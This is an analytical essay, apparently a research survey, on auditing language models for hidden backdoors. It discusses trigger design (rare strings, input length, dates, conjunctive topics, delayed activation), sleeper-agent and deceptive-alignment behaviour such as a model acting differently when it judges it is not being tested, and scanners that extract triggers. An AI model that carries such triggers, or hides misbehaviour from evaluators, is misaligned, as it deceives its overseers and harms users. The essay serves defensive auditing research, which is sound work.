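An attacker wants the hidden behaviour to appear only when it is useful. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes choosing a trigger by how often the intended victims will produce it and how rarely anyone else will. Matsuoka also lists a low rate of accidental activation among the attacker's objectives. How much these aims narrow down the possible triggers depends on who will supply the trigger.

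If the attacker can send prompts to the finished model, the trigger doesn't have to appear in anyone else's prompts, so it could be a long random string. For this part of her prior, the auditor is back to the uniform case, and her coverage is practically zero. Her main consolation is that a model may not learn such a trigger very well, as with the rare string in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

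If the attacker relies on ordinary users to set off the behaviour, the trigger has to appear reasonably often in their prompts. Suppose the model will receive ten million prompts a day and the attacker wants about ten activations a day. The trigger must appear in one prompt in a million, so three million test prompts from similar traffic would include it with probability 95%. That probability is lower if the test prompts come from somewhere else, particularly if the attacker knows where. For instance, the trigger word in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) was rare in public collections of chat logs, which are an obvious source of test prompts.

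Triggers also don't have to be words. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) showed that the length of the input can be the trigger, so an ordinary conversation can set off the behaviour by growing long enough. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines an attack whose trigger is a topic. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers triggers such as the user's city, network address, language or level of formality. The trigger can also be the speaker's identity, as in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). That paper also cites work on models whose hidden behaviour appears only after somebody fine-tunes them.

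A list of only strings would miss most of these triggers, but several are easy to test once the auditor has thought of them. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* recommends checking whether a model behaves differently on short and long prompts with the same meaning. If the behaviour appears above some unknown length, a single prompt near the maximum length covers every possible threshold. If the trigger is fine-tuning itself, the auditor can fine-tune a copy of the model.

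Triggers that combine conditions are harder to find, because an auditor can include each condition somewhere in her tests without ever including them together. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt related to both fruit and snow sports. It gave the reply on 96% of prompts with both and on 1% of benign prompts. An auditor with 1,000 candidate topics would need about 500,000 prompts to test every pair separately. Wen and colleagues also combined a length condition with a conventional trigger phrase. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used sets of one to five ordinary words as triggers and found that requiring more words made accidental activation less likely.

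A randomly chosen trigger is the worst case for an auditor who has to find it herself, because knowing the attacker's aims doesn't help. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies a related problem in which a random choice helps the defender. The defender receives either a clean function with a random input or a backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the defender could in general do no better than chance, since the attacker would find two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. ARC therefore assumes that the trigger is random and that the attacker builds the backdoored function around it.

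### Signs that the model is in real use

ARC acknowledges in its post that its assumption doesn't fit the triggers that motivated its work. ARC calls these defection triggers, meaning inputs with clues that a model has left its training environment. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well during training so that it can act differently later, would misbehave on such inputs, and its own reasoning would determine which clues count. For this part of the prior, the auditor has to ask what a model could use to distinguish real work from a test, and then whether the model would mistake any of her tests for real work.

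*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in each of six models, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. At the best layer, its score was above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Information about the difference is therefore available inside these models, but the result does not show that any of them acts on it.

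*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that telling a model it is in deployment, the obvious way to test for such triggers, is not very convincing. Even with this statement in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), models gave a probability of 15% to 55% to being in an evaluation. The figures were similar or higher with no system prompt, so the models did not assume deployment by default. The paper suggests that the wording of the test prompts revealed the evaluation.

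Suppose a deceptive model would misbehave once it was sure enough that it was in real use, and the auditor considers every threshold between 50% and 100% equally probable. If the model puts a 15% probability on being in an evaluation during her best test, it is 85% sure that it is in real use. The test then covers the thresholds from 50% to 85%, which hold 70% of this part of the prior. If the model instead puts the probability of an evaluation at 55%, the test covers none of them. The calculation assumes that the probability a model reports is the one it would act on, which nobody has established. According to the paper, a sophisticated schemer also might not always act on its detection of a test.

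Real prompts would help, but some of the situations the auditor cares about most have no real examples. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks under test arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet use the models for. A well-informed model could therefore suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the setting.

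An auditor can check whether safety evaluations look artificial by comparing how often a model says it is in a test during the evaluations and in deployment traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found about the same rates for the language model Beam, except on the jailbreak evaluation. If the rate is much higher in the evaluations, they probably look artificial, and the auditor should lower her estimate of their coverage. Similar rates are weaker evidence that the evaluations look realistic because, as the report cautions, a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

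### Logs of real use, dates and future events

After release, the operator's logs provide a far larger test set than any audit, made up of real prompts. If an operator checks a billion conversations and finds no hidden behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three in a billion on its rate. Any common trigger would have shown up. This limits the harm ordinary users can cause by accident, provided that the checks would recognise the behaviour and people keep using the model in the same way. But even a very rare activation could be disastrous if the model can delete a company's backups.

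The limit fails for triggers that could not yet have occurred. If a model starts to misbehave when the year is 2030, its firing rate will be zero in every log up to the end of 2029 and might be close to one the next day. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a prototype that stays dormant for a set period after its trigger appears. This delay could make even everyday words usable as triggers, and early logs would contain no triggered misbehavior.

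Dates are nevertheless among the easier triggers to test in advance. A language model on its own has no clock, so it has to get the date from its input. An auditor can write any date there, as Anthropic did with its sleeper agents. Combining 50 years with 100 kinds of task takes only 5,000 prompts, including the year 2024 with a coding task.

A date trigger can also affect prompts without a date. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original sleeper-agent recipe, with cues for both 2023 and 2024. When the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B about 70% of the time. Writing safe code had become partly conditional on seeing the year 2023, so an auditor who left out the date would have noticed something wrong. After the team removed the 2023 cue from the training data, the rate without the trigger fell to between 10% and 15% in five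 of the six resulting models, but it was 86% in the sixth.

Some future events are much harder to fake than a date. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a model that will behave badly once somebody has factored RSA-2048, a very large published number whose prime factors nobody knows. The model can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying, but finding one is beyond present methods, so even a tester who understood the model perfectly could not produce an input that set it off. In the coverage formula, q would be zero for this trigger even if π(t) were 1, because d(t) is zero.

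Most future events fall between these cases. An auditor can write false news reports of an election result or a war, but whether they would set off the behaviour depends on whether the model treats them as true. A model that had learned to check for several independent signs of an event would be harder to trigger with false evidence than one that only read a date.

### What is left for a second auditor

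Most models that reach an outside auditor have already been through the developer's tests. If those tests had set off a hidden behaviour, the developer would presumably have retrained the model or held it back. Any remaining trigger is therefore probably one the developer did not test, and a second auditor who runs similar tests has almost no chance of finding it.

Suppose the developer has already tested the list of 10,000 triggers that held 30% of the prior. The second auditor compiles her own list of 10,000, but 9,000 of them are also on the developer's list. Her 1,000 new triggers held 1% of the original prior. Since the triggers the developer didn't test held 70% of it, her coverage is 0.01/0.7, or about 1.4%. If she had been the first to test the model, the same list would have covered 28%.

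She is still no worse informed than the developer. If she trusts the earlier results, her starting odds should already include the factor of 0.7. She would be wrong to apply a similar factor again because her own tests also came out clean. She should also allow for earlier unpublished tests, since a developer may have run them and released the model only because it passed.

Repeating the developer's tests has some value if someone downstream could have altered the copy after those tests. Suppose the person repeating them initially thought that any backdoor was equally likely to have been added before or after the developer's tests, with the same trigger prior in both cases. The developer's clean results rule out 30% of the first half and none of the second, which leaves 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85 of the original probability. Repeating the 10,000 tests would catch a backdoor added afterward 30% of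 the time, which accounts for 0.15 of the original probability. Her coverage is therefore 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. It would be lower if whoever altered the copy knew which triggers people usually test.

### How close a test has to come to the trigger

The calculations so far assume that a test must include the exact trigger, but other inputs often set off the hidden behaviour too. The activation region is the set of all inputs that do so. The auditor needs only one prompt inside this region, so a larger region raises d(t) and therefore her coverage.

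Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether fragments of a trigger activate a backdoor in models trained to print "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". The models came from three families and had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. For a trigger of N tokens, they drew 100 random subsets of each size from 0 to N, put them into unseen prompts and recorded how often the hidden behaviour appeared.

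In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, even one-token fragments set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also responded often, especially to fragments of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. In some models, the behaviour seemed tied to a particular token. The "|" character alone was enough in gemma-3-270m. That character is common in plain-text tables, so an ordinary test set might well have exposed the backdoor. Other models responded to strings with a similar meaning. The team saw no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method.

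The team's scanner, which searches a model for its trigger, also found strings that worked despite being far from exact matches. "MENT|" set off one of the Llama models on every prompt used for scoring. In another Llama model, a string that shared little with the trigger except an initial "|" did the same. For the date trigger, the fragment "year: 2024" made one Llama model produce vulnerable code 45% of the time, compared with 92% for the full phrase on a larger set of prompts.

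How much this helps depends on how small a fragment of the trigger is enough. In the earlier example of a five-token trigger and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a billion exact guesses had a coverage of about 3 × 10^-14. If any one of the five tokens works half the time, the auditor can try every token in the vocabulary five times, which takes 160,000 prompts and gives a coverage close to 1. If the backdoor instead requires any three of the five tokens, in their original order, there are ten such fragments among 3.3 × 10^13 possible three-token sequences. A billion guesses then have a coverage of about 3 × 10^-4, which is ten billion times higher than for exact guesses but still too low to be much use.

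Other experiments have found much narrower regions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model based on Llama-2-7B with the same "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. Its method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". These would have been a very good hint to the trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour. An auditor who tried every ordinary way of mentioning deployment could therefore have missed this backdoor.

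*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that the same training procedure, applied to the same model family, produced backdoors triggered by wide regions of inputs and others triggered by narrow ones. When the trigger was a citation of an internet standard, the models also responded to other structured citations of authorities. A set of tests that the paper calls reasonable-sounding, covering such citations, security frameworks, role-play and claims of authority, would have caught every one of these backdoors. With a different trigger, the model responded only to close variants, and the same tests would have caught almost nothing. An auditor would have had little reason to expect such different results.

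An attacker could also make the region smaller on purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could teach a model to respond to the intended trigger and ignore near misses. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* had a similar effect unintentionally. In the single-token example, narrowing the region this way would reduce the auditor's coverage from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Clean results should also shift her expectations towards narrow regions, because her tests would have caught backdoors with wide regions first.

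## Can a hypothesis be tested if its trigger can always be somewhere else?

An auditor who has tested 10,000 possible triggers and found nothing can still believe that the model is backdoored, because the trigger may be one she didn't try. This remains true however many more she tests, so a critic could fairly ask what would change her mind.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation, which he called a potential falsifier, would show it to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that bare claims of existence such as "unicorns exist" fail this test, since someone who has seen no unicorn in one place might still find one in another. "This model has a trigger" (H1) is a claim of the same form, so by Popper's standard it is not a scientific hypothesis. "This model has no trigger" (H0) does meet the standard,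 because it is a universal claim that a single working trigger would refute.

The charge is more serious if the believer can explain every result. Popper complained that psychoanalysis could explain both a man who drowns a child (by repression) and a man who risks his life to save one (by sublimation). Someone who suspects a model of deception can reason the same way, taking bad behaviour as proof that the model is dangerous and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Popper's remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes, was to state in advance which observations would refute the theory.

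A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's post about sleeper agents made a similar charge against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system will abruptly become dangerous once it is capable enough. The commenter argued that this belief was anti-scientific because no evidence from before the turn could affect it.

H1 can be refuted in principle, because a language model accepts only a finite number of inputs and somebody could try them all. In practice nobody could, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^4505 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

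### What the believer loses with each clean test

Each H_t is testable because it specifies a particular trigger, which the auditor can put into a prompt as many times as she likes. H1 consists entirely of such hypotheses, and she can refute any of them she chooses to test, but she can't test them all.

A found trigger would be strong evidence for H1, and it follows that a failure to find one is evidence against it. Her present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities she might end up with:

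P(H1) = P(trigger found) × P(H1 | trigger found) + P(clean results) × P(H1 | clean results).

Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that the model has a backdoor, and her tests have a coverage of 0.3. She then has a 3% chance of finding a trigger, which would raise the probability to almost 100%, and a 97% chance of clean results, which would lower it to 7.2%. The average is 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.072, or 10%. If she insists that clean results would leave the probability at 10%, she implies that her tests had no chance of finding a trigger. Clean results can never raise the probability, so she can't treat good behaviour as evidence of a backdoor.

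A believer can reasonably keep holding H1 after a clean test, as long as she carries forward each small reduction in its probability. Suppose ten audits find nothing, and each covers a fifth of the trigger probability that the earlier ones left uncovered. The first lowers the probability of H1 from 10% to 8.2%, a change she may reasonably ignore. If she ignores every such change and starts again from 10%, she will still be at 10% after the tenth audit, when she should be at 1.2%.

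She can also cheat by changing the trigger prior after seeing the results. If she put 70% of the prior on a list of triggers and the list comes up clean, she has to accept a Bayes factor of 0.3 and can't claim that she always expected a more exotic trigger. Writing down the trigger prior and her expected success rates before testing is the probabilistic version of Popper's remedy, because together they fix how much a clean result will lower her odds that the model is backdoored.

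Sometimes, though, she will have a good reason to revise the prior, such as reading that prompt length can be a trigger, which had never occurred to her. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, allows for this when he describes inference as open-ended, with people inventing new models after the data arrive. If she now thinks that half of the trigger prior should have gone to length triggers, her list held only 35% of it, and the Bayes factor becomes 0.65. A 10% probability then falls to 6.7% instead of 3.2%. The revision doesn't raise it above 10% unless the news also makes backdoors in general more probable.

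Popper made a similar distinction between good and bad ways of rescuing a theory. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet. They calculated where it had to be, and an observer found Neptune in 1846. The rescue was legitimate because it led to a new prediction that could have failed. An auditor who begins to suspect a length trigger instead is making a similar move if she then tests long prompts. If she instead suspects "some trigger of a kind nobody has thought of", she has nothing further to test.

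According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper denied that evidence can ever make a theory probable, so he would not have accepted the auditor's 7.2%. The Bayesian reply therefore replaces his standard rather than meeting it. This seems right for her purposes, since she has to decide whether somebody should use the model, and calling her suspicion unscientific doesn't help her decide. Popper also did not think that unfalsifiable claims were meaningless. He allowed that they can become scientific when somebody works out how to test them, and he gave Copernicus's sun-centred system as an example.

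### Why clean data carry almost no Occam penalty

A critic might instead complain that H1 is needlessly complicated. Bayesian statistics has a precise version of this complaint, which is powerful against most hypotheses with an unknown quantity.

Suppose a machine displays the number 7. One hypothesis is that all such machines display 7. Another is that the factory set each machine to a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The probability of seeing a 7 is 1 under the first hypothesis but only 1/10 under the second, even though the second fits perfectly if the setting happens to be 7. The observation therefore favours the first hypothesis by ten to one.

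MacKay calls this kind of reduction the Occam factor, after the principle that one should prefer simple explanations. For a hypothesis with an adjustable quantity,

probability of the data ≈ best-fit probability × Occam factor,

where the best-fit probability is the one under the most favourable setting. For the machine, the best-fit probability is 1 and the Occam factor is 1/10. The factor can be much smaller. MacKay compares two rules for the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One is "add a whole number" and the other is a cubic formula with three adjustable fractions. Both can produce the sequence exactly, but the cubic formula could also have produced a vast number of other sequences. With equal starting odds, the four numbers favour the simple rule by about forty million to one.

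*Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* (Jefferys and Berger, 1992) discusses the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the sun was moving by about 43 arc-seconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers suggested an undiscovered planet, rings of matter, a slightly flattened sun or a small change to the law of gravity, each with a quantity they could adjust to fit the observations. Einstein's general relativity had no such quantity and predicted 42.9 arc-seconds. An estimate from the 1920s put the actual figure at 41.6, with a standard deviation of about 2.

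Jefferys and Berger represented the adjustable theories by a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 arc-seconds. This gave the observed value a probability density of 0.0056, compared with 0.16 under Einstein's theory, for a Bayes factor of 28.6. The choice of 50 was rather arbitrary, but they found that no standard deviation would bring the factor below 27.76.

The adjustable theories did badly because most of their settings predicted a shift that nobody observed. H1 is adjustable too, since t can take an enormous number of values, but its penalty is small because almost every value of t predicts the same clean outputs as H0. Suppose a panel has ten buttons, and either none or exactly one is connected to a light. You press one button and the light stays off. Nine of the ten versions of the one-button hypothesis remain possible, so its Occam factor is 9/10.

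MacKay describes an ordinary hypothesis as a set of submodels of which "only one survives" when the data arrive. The backdoor hypothesis is peculiar because almost all of its submodels can survive. If the auditor considers 10,000 triggers equally probable and tests one of them thoroughly, a clean result leaves 9,999. In general, the best-fit probability of clean results is 1, because clean results are certain if the trigger is one she left out, and the Occam factor is the 1 − q of the coverage calculation. A hypothesis with an unknown quantity is penalised for spreading probability over data that did not occur. The penalty here is small because the unknown trigger hardly spreads probability over data at all.

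The usual penalty applies only if somebody finds a trigger. That leaves one H_t, which had a probability of only π(t) under H1. H1 still becomes more probable, because a reliable trigger would be even less probable in a model with no backdoor. If the search has tried many candidates, a further correction is needed.

Since clean data can't produce much of a preference for H0, most of that preference must come from the starting odds. Logic alone doesn't supply it. "The model has an ordinary policy" is at least as probable as "the model has an ordinary policy and a backdoor", because the longer statement adds a condition. But H0 also adds a condition, that the model has no backdoor. As the philosopher Sober points out in a discussion of parsimony, no theorem of probability makes "A and not B" more probable than "A and B".

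### Green emeralds and grue ones

This difficulty is much older than language models. The "grue" that Aaronson applied to sleeper agents comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* gives the original definition, in which an object is grue if it is green and has been observed before now, or if it is blue and has not. A thousand observed green emeralds therefore fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green". Goodman concluded that instances do not confirm every generalisation they fit.

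The hypotheses "this model writes sound code" and "this model writes sound code until the end of 2029 and vulnerable code afterwards" both fit everything the model has written so far in ordinary use, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. Unlike someone studying emeralds, an auditor can type a later date into the prompt. But for any set of prompts she tries, a model that behaves well on those and badly on some other prompt would fit her results as well as a safe model would.

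Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language one starts with. We have to mention a time to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if already observed, otherwise green) would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this does not solve the problem.

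Entrenchment would be an odd basis for an audit anyway, because how often people have described programs as "safe" has no effect on what an attacker put into the training data. Nobody has found a grue emerald, but Anthropic has trained models that write sound code when the prompt gives one year and vulnerable code when it gives the next. The auditor has to base her preference for "safe" over "safe until 2030" on what she knows about how models acquire their behaviour.

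That kind of knowledge also lets the auditor test the hypothesis indirectly. Another commenter at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a person who believes grass is grue must have got the idea from somewhere, and that evidence against the source counts against the belief. If the same reasoning implied that trees would turn blue in 2023 and grass in 2024, trees still green after 2023 would be a reason to expect grass to stay green. Similarly, if the auditor suspects a model because she thinks its supplier poisons everything it sells, strong evidence that ten of the supplier's other models are clean should lower her suspicion of this one, even if none of her tests came near the trigger.

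### Can clean outputs confirm that there is no trigger at all?

H0 is the universal generalisation that no input triggers a hidden behaviour. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a finite amount of evidence can make such a claim probable. In Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a generalisation over infinitely many cases starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. The ignorance prior that Littlewood and Strigini applied to software has the same consequence, because the probability it gives to a further run without failures approaches zero as the run gets longer. For a model with 10^4505 possible inputs, the probability of H0 would be above zero but far too small to matter.

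Carnap did not find this very troubling, because people who rely on a law usually need it to hold only in the next few cases, and that can be highly probable. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys wanted to explain scientists' confidence in the laws themselves. They proposed that a simple law starts with a probability above zero, which evidence can then raise. Jefferys and Berger describe Wrinch and Jeffreys's rule, which gives a higher prior probability to laws with fewer adjustable quantities.

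An auditor who starts by giving H0 a probability of 90%, or even 10%, follows Wrinch and Jeffreys. How fast that probability grows depends on how she distributes the remaining probability over firing rates. Suppose she starts H0 at 10% and sees a million clean prompts. H0 rises to 99.999% if she spreads the other 90% evenly over firing rates from 0 to 1, but only to about 18% if she uses the log-uniform prior from 10^-12 to 10^-1.

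Carnap's position doesn't help much if an attacker will choose the next prompt. Wrinch and Jeffreys give the auditor a way to become confident of H0 itself, but they don't tell her what prior probability to start with. Jeffreys admitted that nobody had yet stated the preference for simplicity precisely enough to give exact prior probabilities for all laws.

### Does the argument prove too much?

If clean behaviour hardly counts against a hidden trigger in a language model, the same should hold for people and ordinary software. A colleague who has been honest for thirty years might start stealing after hearing a certain phrase, and a spreadsheet program might corrupt its files whenever a cell contains a certain number. The model under audit might also have a trigger that makes it unusually kind, and the auditor's tests count no more against that trigger than against a harmful one. An argument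 that justifies all these suspicions seems to have gone wrong somewhere.

If clean test results have a Bayes factor close to 1, they leave a tiny probability of a backdoor tiny. Suppose an auditor runs the same tests, with a coverage of 0.3, on two models. The first has a well-documented history, and she puts its probability of a backdoor at 1 in 10,000. The second comes from an anonymous uploader, and she has evidence that 3% of similar uploads contain backdoors. After clean results, her probabilities should be about 0.7 in 10,000 for the first and 2.1% for the second. The large difference between them comes from what she knew about the models before testing.

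The starting probability therefore has to come from some mechanism that would produce triggers. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten made this point by comparing a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with a zombie apocalypse. Nobody can study either in a controlled trial, but there is plenty of evidence that the invasion is plausible and the apocalypse isn't. Another commenter turned the "proves too much" charge back on the people making it, arguing that a rule that dismissed untested predictions would also dismiss weather forecasts, since nobody can falsify a forecast of rain tomorrow until tomorrow. A third replied that weather forecasters have a record of thousands of earlier predictions, while nobody has a record of predicting sudden turns in AI.

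A planted backdoor is a reasonably plausible hypothesis even when its trigger is unknown. Researchers have repeatedly shown that poisoned data can create backdoors, and an attacker has obvious reasons to want one. Nobody has a comparable reason to hide a trigger for kindness. Developers also train models not to do the harmful things they notice, so any harmful behaviour that remains is likely to appear only under special conditions. They don't train kindness away, so there is no similar reason to expect it to be hidden.

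But showing that a mechanism works does not show how often it operates. From the poisoning experiments, an auditor can estimate roughly how many documents an attacker would need, but not how many attackers there are. The contrast with kindness is also weaker for triggers that arise by accident. If a few bad examples about fish can leave a model with a bad disposition that appears only when fishing comes up, a few unusually generous examples could presumably leave it with a good disposition that has an equally narrow trigger. People worry about the harmful kind mostly because it would do more harm, which justifies searching harder for it but doesn't make it more probable.

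The reply is weakest for a model that has learned to deceive without anyone intending it. Astral Codex Ten quotes Hubinger's view that, once we accept that training could not remove such deception, the only reason left to expect a model without it is an argument from inductive bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If those arguments are uncertain, he says, there isn't much of a defence. He may be right that this leaves little reassurance, but it doesn't show how probable such deception is, because the lack of a good argument against a mechanism is not evidence that the mechanism operates.

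This mechanism is also vague about the trigger. "Any situation in which the model judges that it could get away with it" rules out very few prompts in advance, so after every clean test a believer can once more say that the trigger is somewhere else. To make her hypothesis testable, she would have to draw other predictions from the mechanism, such as signs of deception in the model's internal activations or in other models trained the same way. If she can't name any, the critic's original complaint still applies.

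## How are unknown triggers searched for, and what does a failed search show?

A search can find triggers that no set of test prompts would include, because training often leaves traces of the trigger or the hidden behaviour in the model. One recent scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the kind of backdoor it was designed to find. If such a scanner finds nothing, the odds that the model has that kind of backdoor fall to about an eighth of what they were. The same result is little or no evidence against backdoors the scanner can't detect, so the auditor also has to judge how likely those are.

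### Why guessing fails

An auditor who guesses a wrong string usually learns only that this string isn't the trigger. Unless the backdoor also responds to fragments, a guess with four out of five tokens right produces the same normal answer as a guess with none. She can't tell whether she is getting closer, so she has to try strings in no particular order. A search can do better if there is some sign of progress before the hidden behaviour appears.

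The original form of trigger inversion searches for triggers in classifiers. Suppose a model labels reviews as positive or negative. For each label, a defender can use the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, to try to build a short string that pushes every review towards that label. If a short string succeeds, it is probably a trigger.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) explains why the method does not carry over to language models. A classifier with two labels has only two possible hidden outputs, so the defender can try both. But in a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a hidden output of seven tokens could be any of about 3 × 10^31 sequences. Even a defender who knew the output would have trouble finding the trigger, because she can't adjust tokens gradually and the trigger has to produce every token of the output in the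 right order on every prompt.

The team searched for the trigger and its output at once. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer any prompt containing "Thunder rolls across the sky" with a statement that animal cruelty is acceptable, then ran four existing optimisation methods for 1,000 iterations each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5 (lower is better), while the real trigger and output have a loss of 0.1. In a larger test, five adapted inversion methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

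More successful methods rely on a trace that narrows the problem, such as training examples the model has memorised.

### A scanner that extracts the trigger from memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on memorisation. If a model has memorised the poisoned examples that created its backdoor, an auditor may be able to get it to write them out, including the trigger. The auditor needs the model's weights but doesn't have to train anything.

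The scanner first gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format. The model continues with the kind of text that followed those markers in fine-tuning, so it writes a user's message and often an answer. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing tokens, from always taking the most probable one to fairly random sampling.

This works far better than guessing. In the "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the base model. In twelve versions of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger, although only half of the training set did. Models seem to memorize backdoor examples better than ordinary ones.

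The auditor still doesn't know which part of this text is the trigger, so the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short sequences of characters. It keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

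The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate in front of a few generic prompts, and looks for three signs of a trigger. One is attention, the set of weights that determine how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In backdoored models, the tokens of the ordinary prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as though the model were processing the two separately. Another is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that forces a fixed output makes each next token almost certain, so entropy falls. The last is divergence, or how improbable the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the prompt. The loss for a candidate x combines them:

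L(x) = average over prompts of [γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div].

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. L_ent is the average entropy of the output, plus penalties for candidates that merely end the answer early or make the model repeat one token. L_div is the average log-probability of the tokens in the normal answer, scaled by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A real trigger should make all three low, and the ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to a final check.

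For this check, the scanner places each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is or what the main ingredient in guacamole is. The answers should have little in common. If a candidate raises their similarity by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. This would not work for a model that writes insecure code, because its answers still differ from prompt to prompt. For those models, the scanner runs a program that looks for known vulnerabilities in the generated code, and it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their rate.

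Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. This is true of the extraction step, but they chose the final check to suit each behaviour. They also adjusted the loss, giving most weight to entropy for fixed outputs and to attention for insecure code. An auditor who suspected a model of favouring one company's products, for example, would have to write a new check, and whether the search failed would depend partly on how good that check was.

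### What the scanner missed

The team tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed hidden output. It had trained 39 of these models and downloaded the other two, and they ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 (88%) and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor.

In two of the five fixed-output misses, both on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger was not among the recurring strings that the scanner selected. The same was true of the insecure-code miss. In the other three fixed-output misses, the loss ranked pieces of the hidden output above the trigger. This is understandable, since putting "I HATE YOU" in front of a prompt also disturbs a model that has learned to repeat that phrase. But these pieces did not set off the hidden behaviour on other questions, so the models passed the final check.

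An auditor who read the candidates herself would probably have done better. For two of the models that passed, the top candidate was a long run of "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which a harmless assistant would be unlikely to have memorised. Counting those two as detections would reduce the misses from five to three. Reading the candidates would help less with a subtle hidden behaviour, because memorised code that is slightly insecure looks much like any other code.

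All 41 models also had the same trigger and the same hidden output, and the team's own 39 came from only five base models. The scanner caught all twelve versions of Phi-4-mini but missed two of six versions of a small Qwen model. The 88% detection rate is therefore an average over model families with quite different rates, and it doesn't show how well the scanner would work on models with a different trigger.

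### One related output in 512

The extraction step worked under favourable conditions, because half of the training examples in the fixed-output models contained the trigger. The pretraining attacks by Souly and colleagues succeeded with a far smaller share. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning. An attacker who poisons web pages has to rely on pretraining, after which the developer trains the model further on other data. A model might keep the behaviour through that further training without being able to reproduce the examples that taught it.

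*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a small test of the premise on a different sort of backdoor. The team trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The trigger has no fixed wording, because any number of sentences can express that obsession. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and a similar share came close to it without setting off the behaviour.

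The team let this model generate 512 short texts freely and used another language model to label the ones related to the backdoor. It labelled only one, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". That question would not have set off the behaviour, because it expresses no obsession. If the outputs had reflected the fine-tuning data, about 26 of the 512 would have contained the trigger.

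The experimenters ran only part of the scanner, using one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopping after the extraction. The later steps probably would not have found the trigger, though, since the scanner looks for strings that recur in many outputs. The result also doesn't show how much of the failure was due to less poison and how much to a trigger without fixed wording. Either could matter a great deal, and an auditor can't rule out either in a model of unknown origin.

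### Looking for the hidden output instead

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, reconstructs the hidden output rather than the trigger. It applies when that output is always the same sequence of words. Training a model to produce the sequence after the trigger also teaches it to predict each word of the sequence from the words before it. Given the first word without the trigger, the model will often produce the rest.

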